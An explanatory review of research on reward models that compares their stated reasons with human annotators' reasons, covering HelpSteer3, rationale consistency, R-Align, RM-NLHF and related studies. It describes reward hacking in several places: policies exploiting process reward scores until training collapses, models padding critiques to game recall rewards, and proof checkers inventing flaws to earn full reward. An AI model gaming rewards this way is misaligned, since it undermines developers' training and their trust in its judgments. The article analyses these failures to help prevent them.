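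This is close to the collapse that Tiwari's team saw with automatic labels, and it is the finding that carries over most clearly. Better labels of the same kind would probably not have prevented it, because PRM800K's labellers judged steps in attempted solutions, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error to mark. Information about the outcome did help. When the team also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, accuracy reached 53.3 percent and training remained stable.

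That remedy has limits too. In another run with both rewards, the team doubled the weight on the PRM's scores, and the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five steps after these solutions first appeared. The PRM did not penalise the repetition, which the team attributes to a lack of such patterns in the PRM's training data.

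Gadetsky and colleagues used the same training code with their own PRM, which was trained on human labels. When the policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy on three benchmarks reached 45.8 percent before training collapsed, compared with 43.2 percent from rewarding correct answers. This policy, too, improved before it began to exploit the scores. Their seven-billion-parameter policy collapsed much sooner than Cheng's, although both started from the same model. The two PRMs were both trained on PRM800K but started from different language models, so how soon a policy begins to exploit a PRM evidently depends on more than the human labels.

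No other group appears to have repeated the eight edits or the rewording test, on human-labelled PRMs or any others. The closest later work applies the method to reward models that score whole answers. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) had lawyers prepare sound answers to questions about law, policy and compliance, then had GPT-5-mini introduce one kind of fault into each while keeping its length and structure. The faulty versions were on average 1 percent longer. These pairs, together with others from an existing benchmark, formed a test of 13 kinds of fault.

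Eight reward models gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models were therefore responding to more than length and layout, but some results were far below these averages. When the flawed version was a legal answer with its caveats removed, one three-billion-parameter model scored the sound version higher in only 21.4 percent of pairs.

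## Comparing reward models' reasons with expert comments in HelpSteer3

When a reward model outputs only a score, researchers have to alter its inputs to find out what it responds to. A generative reward model also writes out its reasons, so researchers can compare these with the reasons people gave for the same choice. Two teams at Alibaba have done this with the comments in HelpSteer3-Preference (HelpSteer3 for short), both to evaluate reward models and to train new ones. (The dataset paper and both later studies have a first author named Wang.)

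### The annotators and their comments

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had 17 language models answer prompts that people had sent to chatbots. More than 6,400 annotators compared 40,476 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science and mathematics questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English answers. The remaining 46 percent of pairs covered general topics and had no such requirement, so only part of the dataset has expert comments.

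Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They rated the pair, briefly justified the rating, and wrote a longer comment on each answer by itself. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Annotators could search the web but not use AI tools. The published version has ratings and short reasons from up to three annotators per pair, according to NVIDIA's dataset card.

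The ratings agree closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, partly because the team had already removed outlying ratings and every pair on which wide disagreement remained. The figure also doesn't measure whether the comments agree. Two people can both rate the first answer much better even if one objects to an error in the second answer and the other objects to its length.

### From comments to single reasons

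Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team built a benchmark from 1,000 of these pairs, with 250 each from general topics, science and mathematics, code, and other languages. For each pair, GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments into one list of separate reasons. The team told it to keep only specific problems with the answers, merge duplicates, and drop points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The team kept pairs with three to seven reasons, averaging 4.37. They checked 93 lists by hand and found them faithful to the comments.

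In one pair, the user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" by her. The second says no source supports the story. GPT-5 reduced three annotators' comments to three faults in the first answer: it has no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it never directly denies the hypnosis, and it digresses about metaphors. GPT-5 discarded one annotator's comment that Hurd's first name was Douglas, because that comment did not criticise either answer.

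### The matching score

The Qwen team then gave the same pairs to 19 language models. Each model had to predict which answer human experts would prefer, after listing its five most important reasons. Another language model, Qwen3 Plus, scored how fully each of the model's reasons expressed each human one, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. A vague reason, such as a claim that an answer is illogical with no indication of where, scored 0.

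Each reason could count only once, so a model could not earn credit for several human reasons with one broad complaint. If s_ij is the score for matching human reason i with model reason j, and π is any set of one-to-one matches, the total for a pair of answers is:

S = max over π of Σ s_ij

Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the model recovers. For N pairs of answers, where H_k is the list of human reasons for pair k and |H_k| is its length:

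rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ S_k / |H_k|

The team's main example is a request for ads for a product called Tips, built around the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred the second answer, and their list has four points:

1. The first answer leaves out the name "Tips".
2. The first answer uses hashtags, which do not suit ads.
3. The first answer goes over 100 characters.
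4. The second answer leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose the second answer. Among its reasons, o3-mini wrote that the second answer labels its ads as under 100 characters, uses appealing emoji and separates the options clearly, but it recovered none of the four points. The larger o3 cited the missing name, the excessive length and the missing idea of playing in advance, which matched three of the four points and scored 0.75. The length complaint is correct only if hashtags count, because the first ad in the losing answer has 119 characters with them and 95 without.

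The fourth point is a fault in the answer the annotators preferred, so it can't be a reason they preferred it. But o3 got as much credit for mentioning it as for mentioning the missing name. Similarly, the first item on the team's list for a question about the television series *Continuum* is irrelevant information in the winning answer. Rationale consistency therefore measures how much of what the annotators noticed also appears in a model's reasons, including points that don't explain the annotators' choice.

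### Results for 19 models

Across the benchmark, o3 and o3-mini agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The study dates from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

The Qwen team calls right answers with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In a 2019 report that the team cites, Hubinger and co-authors originally used the term for a model that has its own goals and behaves well in training so that developers won't change them. Nothing in the o3-mini example suggests such a plan. A model that praises emoji instead of counting characters may simply be judging by what is easiest to see. "Spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons,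 is a better name for this problem. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it in *R-Align*.

### What a score of 0.4 means

A model with five slots can recover at most five of seven human reasons, so its maximum score on such a pair is 5/7, or 0.71. This limit has little effect on the overall results because most lists are shorter. The lists average 4.37 reasons and range from three to seven, so the maximum for the whole benchmark is at least about 0.90.

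The score a person would get is harder to estimate, because each list combines the comments of several annotators, who may have noticed different things. Going by the comments the team quotes, one of the three annotators in the Thatcher example mentioned only the unsupported "mesmerized" remark and would have recovered one reason out of three. A model that scores 0.4 might therefore be about as good as a single annotator or much worse. Scoring new annotators against the same lists would show which.

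The measure also ignores everything on a model's list that doesn't match. Suppose a model recovers two of four human reasons and fills its other three slots with false claims. It scores 0.5, the same as a model that fills those slots with true and important points that no annotator wrote down. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 objected that the first answer turned to Howe and ignored Douglas Hurd, who did serve in Thatcher's cabinet. It earned nothing for this, even though an annotator had brought up the name Douglas, because that remark was no longer on the list. (GPT-5 recovered all three listed reasons, so its score was still 1.)

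The team ran two checks, and both support using the score to rank models. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of Qwen3 Plus, the scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983). The ranking also stayed fairly similar on 207 pairs of creative writing with comments from different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). However, the first check shows only that two language models agree about what counts as a match, and people might not agree with them. Neither check can show whether the reasons a model lists are faithful, meaning that it based its verdict on them.

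### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict

The Qwen team also used the human lists to train generative reward models. In training, the order of a model's reasons matters as well as how many of them match. The reward for reasons is average precision:

R_reasons = Σ P@k · hit(k) / |H|

Here hit(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, P@k is the share of its first k reasons that match, and |H| is the number of human reasons. Suppose the model matches two of four human reasons. If the matches come first and third on its list, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A false reason near the top can therefore lower the reward, but one after the last match still does not affect it. The team did not limit the number of reasons during training, so a model could keep adding reasons to try for another match.

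The combined reward multiplies this by the reward for the verdict, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

R = R_reasons · R_verdict

A correct guess with no matching reasons earns nothing, and neither do good reasons followed by the wrong verdict.

When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them, since its reward no longer depended on the verdict. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons annotators would write without using them to choose a verdict. Multiplying the rewards for the reasons and the verdict trains the model to get both right, but it doesn't require the verdict to come from the reasons.

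The table shows rationale consistency before and after training. DeepSeek-R1 did the matching for these scores, while a smaller Qwen model did it during training, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting the Qwen model's quirks.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome-only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

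Outcome-only training made the model's reasons less like the annotators' on both tests. During training, the reward for correct verdicts was almost the same under both methods, so a developer watching only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in reasons.

The combined reward raised consistency by 0.121 on HelpSteer3, the source of its training comments, but by only 0.014 on creative writing. The creative writing gain could be due to chance, since it was measured on 207 pairs with no error estimate. The combined reward seems mainly to have prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused there. Much of what the model learned may be specific to HelpSteer3's annotators, their guidelines or the topics they covered.

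### How the reasons changed

DeepSeek-R1 also checked each reason for seven common flaws. Before training, 17.76 percent of the model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. Outcome-only training raised this to 61.97 percent, and the combined reward lowered it to 0.05 percent. Comments on style alone became much more common with outcome-only training, but stayed close to their original level with the combined reward.

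GPT-5 kept only problems when it made the human lists, so a model had little to gain from praising an answer. This makes the near-disappearance of praise less impressive. The increase in praise under outcome-only training is more informative because that reward didn't use the lists. The Qwen team argues that the model comes to rely on easier cues because checking evidence takes effort and does little to raise the outcome reward. The model may also pick a winner first and then praise it.

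One pair of answers describes the moves of a video game fighter called Valencia Inferno. The annotators criticised the second answer for writing "streets of anger" instead of "streets of rage", formatting its lists inconsistently, and leaving out a section on unique abilities. The untrained model found one of these faults, and the model with the combined reward found all three.

The outcome-only model found none of the annotators' points on the list. It praised the first answer for its formatting and for including all the required sections, but didn't say which section the second answer lacked. It also correctly noted that the second answer misspells "Valencia" as "Valcia", but this didn't count because the list didn't include that mistake. The model's reasons did get worse in this example, but the score of zero exaggerates how bad they were.

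### Gains in accuracy

The Qwen team tested whether reward models that give better reasons also give better verdicts. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For Arena Hard v2, the team used the larger reward model to train a policy and then scored the policy's answers. The ranges in brackets are the team's reported confidence intervals.

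| Test | Reward model | Outcome-only | Combined reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 3.1 |
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 2.2 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3-14B | 70.0% | 79.1% | 9.1 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.7% | 82.0% | 6.3 |
| Arena Hard v2, hard prompts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.1% (17.5–20.9) | 21.2% (19.6–23.4) | 2.1 |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.0% (60.3–63.6) | 69.1% (67.5–71.0) | 7.1 |

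The RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores have no confidence intervals. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the larger model's gain amounts to 22 more correct verdicts. If the two scores were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on their difference would be about six points, just under the gain. The true margin is probably narrower because both versions judged the same pairs. The smaller model's gain of 9.1 points is less likely to be due to chance.

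Of the larger model's 22 extra correct verdicts, 12 were on knowledge questions, eight on code, two on reasoning and none on mathematics. Wang and colleagues think the improvement on code suggests that the model learned to check whether code works. Eight verdicts are weak evidence for that, although the model's score on RM-Bench's code questions also rose, from 81.3 to 84.4 percent.

On Arena Hard v2, the intervals overlap for hard prompts but are far apart for creative writing. The team suggests that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careful judge would check and an outcome-only judge would miss. The policy improved most on creative writing, even though the reward model's consistency improved least there. However, the competing policy was trained with the outcome-only reward model, whose consistency on creative writing was 0.168, compared with 0.253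 for the combined reward. The intervals do not account for chance differences between training runs, which could affect any of these comparisons.

These gains are good evidence that rewarding reasons can improve a reward model. They are weaker evidence that people had to write the reasons, because any reward for specific criticisms might make a model examine both answers more closely. Training the same model to match reasons written by another language model would help show whether human authorship matters.

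### A rival method based on core arguments

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen-Character team published a similar method, RM-NLHF, in January 2026. In RM-NLHF, GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from the human comment and from the model's critique, leaves out minor complaints, and measures how far the two sets overlap. This is closer to the Qwen team's strict matching of single reasons than the team suggests when it describes RM-NLHF as relying on the similarity of critiques.

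The main difference is that unmatched arguments count against the model. The overlap is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's arguments that match) with recall (the share of the human arguments that it recovers):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model recovers three of four human arguments. If it lists five arguments, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. If it lists ten, its recall is still 0.75, but its precision falls to 0.30 and its F1 to 0.43. RM-NLHF reports that rewarding recall alone tended to lead to reward hacking, in which the model raised its score without improving its critiques.

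The rewards also differ for correct verdicts with poor reasons. RM-NLHF gives −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 for a correct verdict, plus a fixed bonus of at most 1 if F1 is above 0.5. A correct verdict with irrelevant reasons therefore earns at least half the maximum reward, whereas it earns nothing under the Qwen team's combined reward. Because RM-NLHF's bonus is fixed, a model gains no more from matching every argument than from just passing the threshold.

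To choose a measure, the RM-NLHF team labelled 49 model critiques as correct or incorrect and tried to reproduce the labels automatically. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 right when it judged the critiques directly and 45 when it compared their core arguments with the human comment using F1. GPT-5-mini improved from 24 to 42. The test is small, and it would favour comparison with human comments if the labellers had used those comments as their guide. Recall over all the human points did best, with 46 right, but the team considered a different measure safest to train on.

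Rewarding a seven-billion-parameter model for matching human comments improved its accuracy on all seven benchmarks, raising the average from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8, but the seven scores average 63.4.) The team then trained one policy with this reward model, RM-NLHF, and another with an outcome-only reward model, and had four language models compare the policies' answers. The RM-NLHF policy won 52.3 percent of comparisons and lost 39.4 percent. All four judges preferred it, by margins of about 5 to 23 percentage points. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

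The reasons changed in much the same way as in the Qwen team's study. The outcome-only model used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the model trained on human comments used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often. The drift towards generic praise is therefore less likely to come from one team's setup, although both teams used HelpSteer3. The studies started from different models and mostly used different benchmarks, so their results can't show which reward works better.

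Both methods need human comments, which most preference datasets lack. RM-NLHF first rewarded reasons on the pairs with comments and only verdicts on the rest, but this did worse than rewarding only verdicts on all pairs. It then trained a second model to predict the reward for reasons on pairs without comments. The second model's predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed during training, so RM-NLHF kept retraining it on the pairs with comments.

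## Correct verdicts for wrong reasons and their effect on training

Lai and colleagues began with two reward models that looked equally accurate. RRM-32B is a specialised generative reward model with 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B is a general language model, less than half that size, which they prompted to compare answers. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B chose the preferred answer in 74.7 percent of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 74.1 percent. Their scores were also within a point of each other on PPE-Preference, a record of people's votes between chatbot answers, and on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

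The team then used each reward model to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, code and conversation, while the test scores of the one trained with RRM-32B fell as training went on.

### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the reasons the two models gave. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. One answer sympathises and offers advice in bullet points. The other explains what the amygdala does and recommends more practice. The reference judgment prefers the first answer for its empathy, while the reward model prefers it because bullet points are easier to scan.

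This is spurious correctness. Suppose a reward model judges N pairs and gets C of them right, and in X of those C its reasons fail to match the reference. Then:

accuracy = C / N

spurious correctness = X / C

fidelity score = (C − X) / N

The fidelity score counts a pair only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. Since (C − X)/N is the same as (C/N) · (1 − X/C), it follows that:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

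On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy, at 74.7 and 74.1 percent, but spurious correctness was 59.0 percent for RRM-32B and 40.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. Multiplying accuracy by the share of correct verdicts that were not spurious gives fidelity scores of 0.306 (0.747 × 0.410) for RRM-32B and 0.445 (0.741 × 0.600) for Qwen3-14B, a gap of about 14 points.

Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, did the matching by identifying the decisive factors in the reference and checking whether they appeared explicitly in the reward model's output. Vague remarks, such as "A is more detailed", and invented faults counted as failures. The result is pass or fail, whereas rationale consistency gives partial credit for each human reason.

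### How common it is

Stronger models mostly had lower rates of spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 12.5 percent for Claude-Sonnet-4.5 when it reasoned before answering, 11.7 percent for GPT-5-thinking and 5.6 percent for Gemini-3-Pro itself. Lai and colleagues also report that reasoning first reduces the rate. It did for most of the models they compared, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 24.9 to 29.5 percent on HelpSteer3 and also rose on the other two benchmarks.

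To see what training does, the team started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and gave each either outcome-only training or their own method, R-Align, which gave a reward only if the verdict was right and the reasons matched the reference. (An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the matching during training because Gemini-3-Pro was too expensive to call that often.)

Outcome-only training raised Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 percent, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2 percent. Accuracy rose in both cases, to 75.5 and 76.3 percent, so once again it didn't reflect the difference in reasons. In the smaller model, outcome-only training lowered spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 45.8 to 44.6 percent but raised it slightly on the other two benchmarks. Rewarding only the verdict therefore doesn't always make the reasons worse, though it did little to improve them here.

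### What happened to the policies

Each reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another language model, STEP3-VL-10B. The policy received +1 if the reward model preferred its answer and −1 if not. An answer much longer than the fixed one received −1 regardless of the verdict, which limited how much the policy could gain by padding.

The policy never received the reward model's reasons, so they can matter for training only if they help predict the reward model's verdicts on new answers. A reward model that actually chooses by bullet points is right about the failed presentation, where the kind answer happens to have them. It will be wrong once the policy starts to write cold answers with bullet points. The policies that learned to send PRMs birthday greetings had found a more extreme case of this kind of error.

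The table shows the HelpSteer3 results for each reward model and the average score of the resulting policy on eight benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | – | 53.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
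| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the policy trained with the R-Align reward model scored more than two points higher than the one trained with the outcome-only reward model. At 14 billion parameters, the largest gains were 4.0 to 4.5 points, on three tests of general conversation. Language models grade all three tests, so some of the gain could come from a style that such graders score highly. The paper gives one score per policy and doesn't estimate how much scores would vary between training runs.

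Across all seven reward models, the correlation with policy average was 0.947 for fidelity score on HelpSteer3 but only 0.366 for accuracy. Lai and colleagues conclude that fidelity predicts how well a policy will perform much better than accuracy does.

### How much the correlations can bear

Both correlations are based on only seven reward models, and these are closely related. Six are Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, with or without further training. The seventh, RRM-32B, has the lowest fidelity, above-average accuracy and apparently the worst policy, so it has a large influence on both correlations. Readers can recalculate them without it from the published scores.

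| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on every benchmark, but accuracy now appears to have some value. With only six data points, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.81 runs from about zero to 0.98, so the remaining difference between the two measures on HelpSteer3 could easily be due to chance.

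The fidelity score also mispredicts some comparisons between policies. Outcome-only training slightly raised the eight-billion-parameter model's fidelity, but its policy got slightly worse. The same training lowered the larger model's fidelity by more than four points, but its policy got slightly better. The policies differ by half a point or less, so the differences may be noise. Still, the clearest case of reasons deteriorating, the rise from 40.0 to 46.9 percent, did no visible harm to the policy.

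The paper doesn't report a final score for the policy trained with RRM-32B, but a score of about 54.8 would produce both of the published HelpSteer3 correlations. That is slightly above the policy's score of 53.9 before training. The policy seems to have lost most of an early gain, which is a bad result but milder than the "performance collapse" the paper describes.

Another possible explanation is that RRM-32B is the only one of Lai's seven reward models that doesn't come from Qwen3, the policy's family. (Its starting model was a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, according to the RM-NLHF study by Wang and colleagues.) Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. Those reward models gave only scores,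 so the effect may not carry over to ones that also give reasons, but a fair comparison would use two reward models from the same family.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers another possible explanation. In its experiments, the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's own answers predicted progress in training better than accuracy alone did. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score leaves the policy with little to learn from. Low variance seems less likely to explain the RRM-32B result, because the reward rose steadily in that run, which shows that the policy was learning something even though it didn't do better on the tests.

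The RM-NLHF study provides better evidence for the link, because both of its reward models started from the model that wrote the answers. Besides training policies with them, Wang and colleagues used each to pick the best of N answers to problems in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. Without any selection, the model that wrote the answers solved 77.1 percent of the problems. As N rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the share solved fell from 76.3 to 75.8 to 75.0 percent with the outcome-only reward model, but rose from 77.0 to 81.0 to 86.0 percent with the one trained on human comments. At N = 8, the difference is 18 problems out of 164. The gap was much smaller on mathematics problems, at 67.6 against 66.0 percent.

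### One model in three roles

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether models' reasons matched them, and it also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness. It is hard to say how much its score was due to its writing and judging roles.

Only the HelpSteer3 references draw on human comments. Gemini-3-Pro received the annotators' comments, with instructions to treat them as the truth, follow the majority, and give factual errors more weight than matters of taste. For the other two benchmarks, which have labels but no comments, Gemini-3-Pro was told which answer had won and asked to explain why. If it found no important difference between the answers, it was told to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting.

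Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons for PPE-Preference, but when it judged those pairs itself, it agreed with the human label only 62.7 percent of the time. So it wrote reasons for many choices it would not have made, and nobody knows what the voters' own reasons were. A mismatch with the reference is weak evidence of whether a reward model has learned what people care about. Gemini-3-Pro's spurious correctness on this benchmark was 1.6 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for GPT-5-thinking, as expected if a model agrees easily with its own explanations.

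Other studies give grounds for the suspicion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8 percent of the effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini-2.5-Pro, an earlier model in the same series.

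The R-Align models' scores may be inflated too, because the models trained on references by Gemini-3-Pro, which then graded them against more of its own references. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes this kind of contamination, in which a judge inflates a model's scores because the judge is related to the source of the model's training data. Part of the fall from 46.9 to 29.2 percent could therefore come from the models learning which points Gemini-3-Pro tends to raise. This objection applies less to the policy results, because Gemini-3-Pro did not supply the policies' rewards. But those results can't show that human reasons were responsible, because a stronger model's knowledge went into every reference.

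The RM-NLHF study, which used the human comments directly, found flawed reasons behind 26.1 percent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct verdicts, more than twice the 12.4 percent that Lai's team reports for the same model. Gemini-2.5-Pro also did the matching in the RM-NLHF study, so any bias towards its own reasons would have lowered that study's figure. The two teams used different rules for what counts as a match, which could account for some of the difference. The rates can be compared within a study but not between studies.

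*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked models' judgments of mathematical proofs against references written by people. Experts found the errors in proofs by language models, and other models then judged the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs. It rejected only 55.1 percent of the invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were spurious by this standard. The problem evidently doesn't depend on using references written by Gemini, and it also appeared in models newer than any that Lai's team tested.

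Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier in two ways. The version rewarded for both its analysis and its verdict rejected 72.1 percent of invalid proofs, while the version rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3 percent. They tested both versions on 94 proofs, some of them valid, so the difference is only a few proofs.

### Several good reasons for one verdict

A reward model can fail the match by naming a real fault that the reference leaves out. Rationale consistency has the same weakness. Lai and colleagues accept that this could happen but think it matters little in practice. They argue that GPT-5-thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and other strong models rarely fail the match, so the decisive reason must be fairly objective on good preference data.

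The agreement of GPT-5-thinking and Claude with the reference carries some weight, since neither model comes from Google. However, language models can agree with one another and still differ from people, and a language model wrote the reference. Strong models may also write fuller critiques, and a critique with six true points is more likely to include the decisive one than a critique with two.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue against using reference reasons at all, because an explanation can resemble the reference and still rest on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to check whether each claim in an explanation has support, whether the explanation covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows from it. When several sampled judgments all reach the right verdict, training favours the one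 with the best explanation.

DeCert used the preference labels in HelpSteer3 but none of its comments. The resulting model's reasons still came closer to the human ones, with average precision rising from 0.206 to 0.262 on the benchmark the Qwen team made from those comments. This supports the suspicion that some of the benefit doesn't depend on people writing the reasons.

The same team compared Lai's eight-billion-parameter R-Align model with an outcome-only version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained themselves. On RM-Bench, R-Align scored 72.8 percent and the outcome-only model scored 73.5 percent. On JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right with the answers in both orders, R-Align scored 48.6 percent and the outcome-only model scored 48.3 percent. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it provides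 no evidence that R-Align is the better judge outside Lai's own tests.

Another way around the problem is to have people rate explanations instead of writing them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a proof checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They asked experts whether the faults a checker listed were real and justified its score, then trained a second model on those ratings. The checker therefore gets credit for real faults that nobody expected. Adding the second model's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the checker's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before.

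The second model also produced those quality figures, so the checker may have learned to give output that this model rates highly. Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *DUAL RM*, compare the general problem to a set of Russian dolls. Every model that checks reasons needs another to check it, and at some point people have to do the checking.

### Correcting for matching errors

In Lai's study, annotators judged whether Qwen3-14B's reasons agreed with the reference on 53 HelpSteer3 items where the model had reached the right verdict. Gemini-3-Pro's decisions had an F1 of 0.904 against the annotators'. This is good agreement on whether the reasons matched the reference, but the comparison didn't test whether the reference was a fair account of the original comments.

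F1 also merges two kinds of error, and a correction needs them separately. Take an invented matcher that flags 90 percent of true mismatches and passes 85 percent of true matches, which means that it wrongly flags the other 15 percent. If θ is the true share of mismatches, the share it flags is:

p = 0.90θ + 0.15(1 − θ) = 0.15 + 0.75θ

An observed rate of 40 percent then means a true rate of (0.40 − 0.15)/0.75, or 33 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, for any score that comes from a language model. In general form:

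θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true mismatches the matcher flags, and specificity is the share of true matches it passes.

If the matcher made errors at the same rates on RRM-32B, correcting for them would change that model's figure from 59.0 percent to 58.7. The gap between the two reward models would then widen from 19 points to 25, so errors that affect both models equally can't have created it. Unequal errors could have, but if both models really had a rate of 33 percent, the matcher would have to wrongly flag about 44 percent of RRM-32B's good explanations and only 15 percent of Qwen3-14B's. That difference would be remarkable, but the human check can't rule it out because it did not include RRM-32B.

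The invented figures can't be right for every model. A matcher that wrongly flags 15 percent of good explanations would almost never report a rate below 15 percent, but Gemini-3-Pro's rate was 5.6 percent. The real matcher may make far fewer such errors. If its specificity were 94.4 percent, the lowest that fits Gemini-3-Pro's result, Qwen3-14B's corrected rate would be about 41 percent, almost the same as the observed one. Alternatively, the matcher may be more lenient with some models' explanations than with others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of error rates for every model assumes this doesn't happen.

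Fifty-three items are too few for a precise correction. If 18 of them were true mismatches and the matcher had the invented error rates, the confidence interval for the true rate would run from 19 to 47 percent, using the formula from Lee and colleagues. In a similar example, they needed about 200 human-labeled items to get the interval under ten percentage points wide.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a real matcher that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper have made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the matcher had a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. If Gemini-3-Pro had those error rates, Qwen3-14B's true rate of spurious correctness would be 44 percent, higher than the 40 percent Lai and colleagues observed.

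## Annotators' written reasons compared with what their choices reward

Annotators may be wrong about why they made a choice, so a model's stated reasons can match an annotator's exactly and still not explain the choice. This mismatch between reasons and choices is the only one of the three possible mismatches that exists before any model is trained on the data.

### Do people know why they chose?

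In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgments. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

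Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. In another experiment, students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some copies left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

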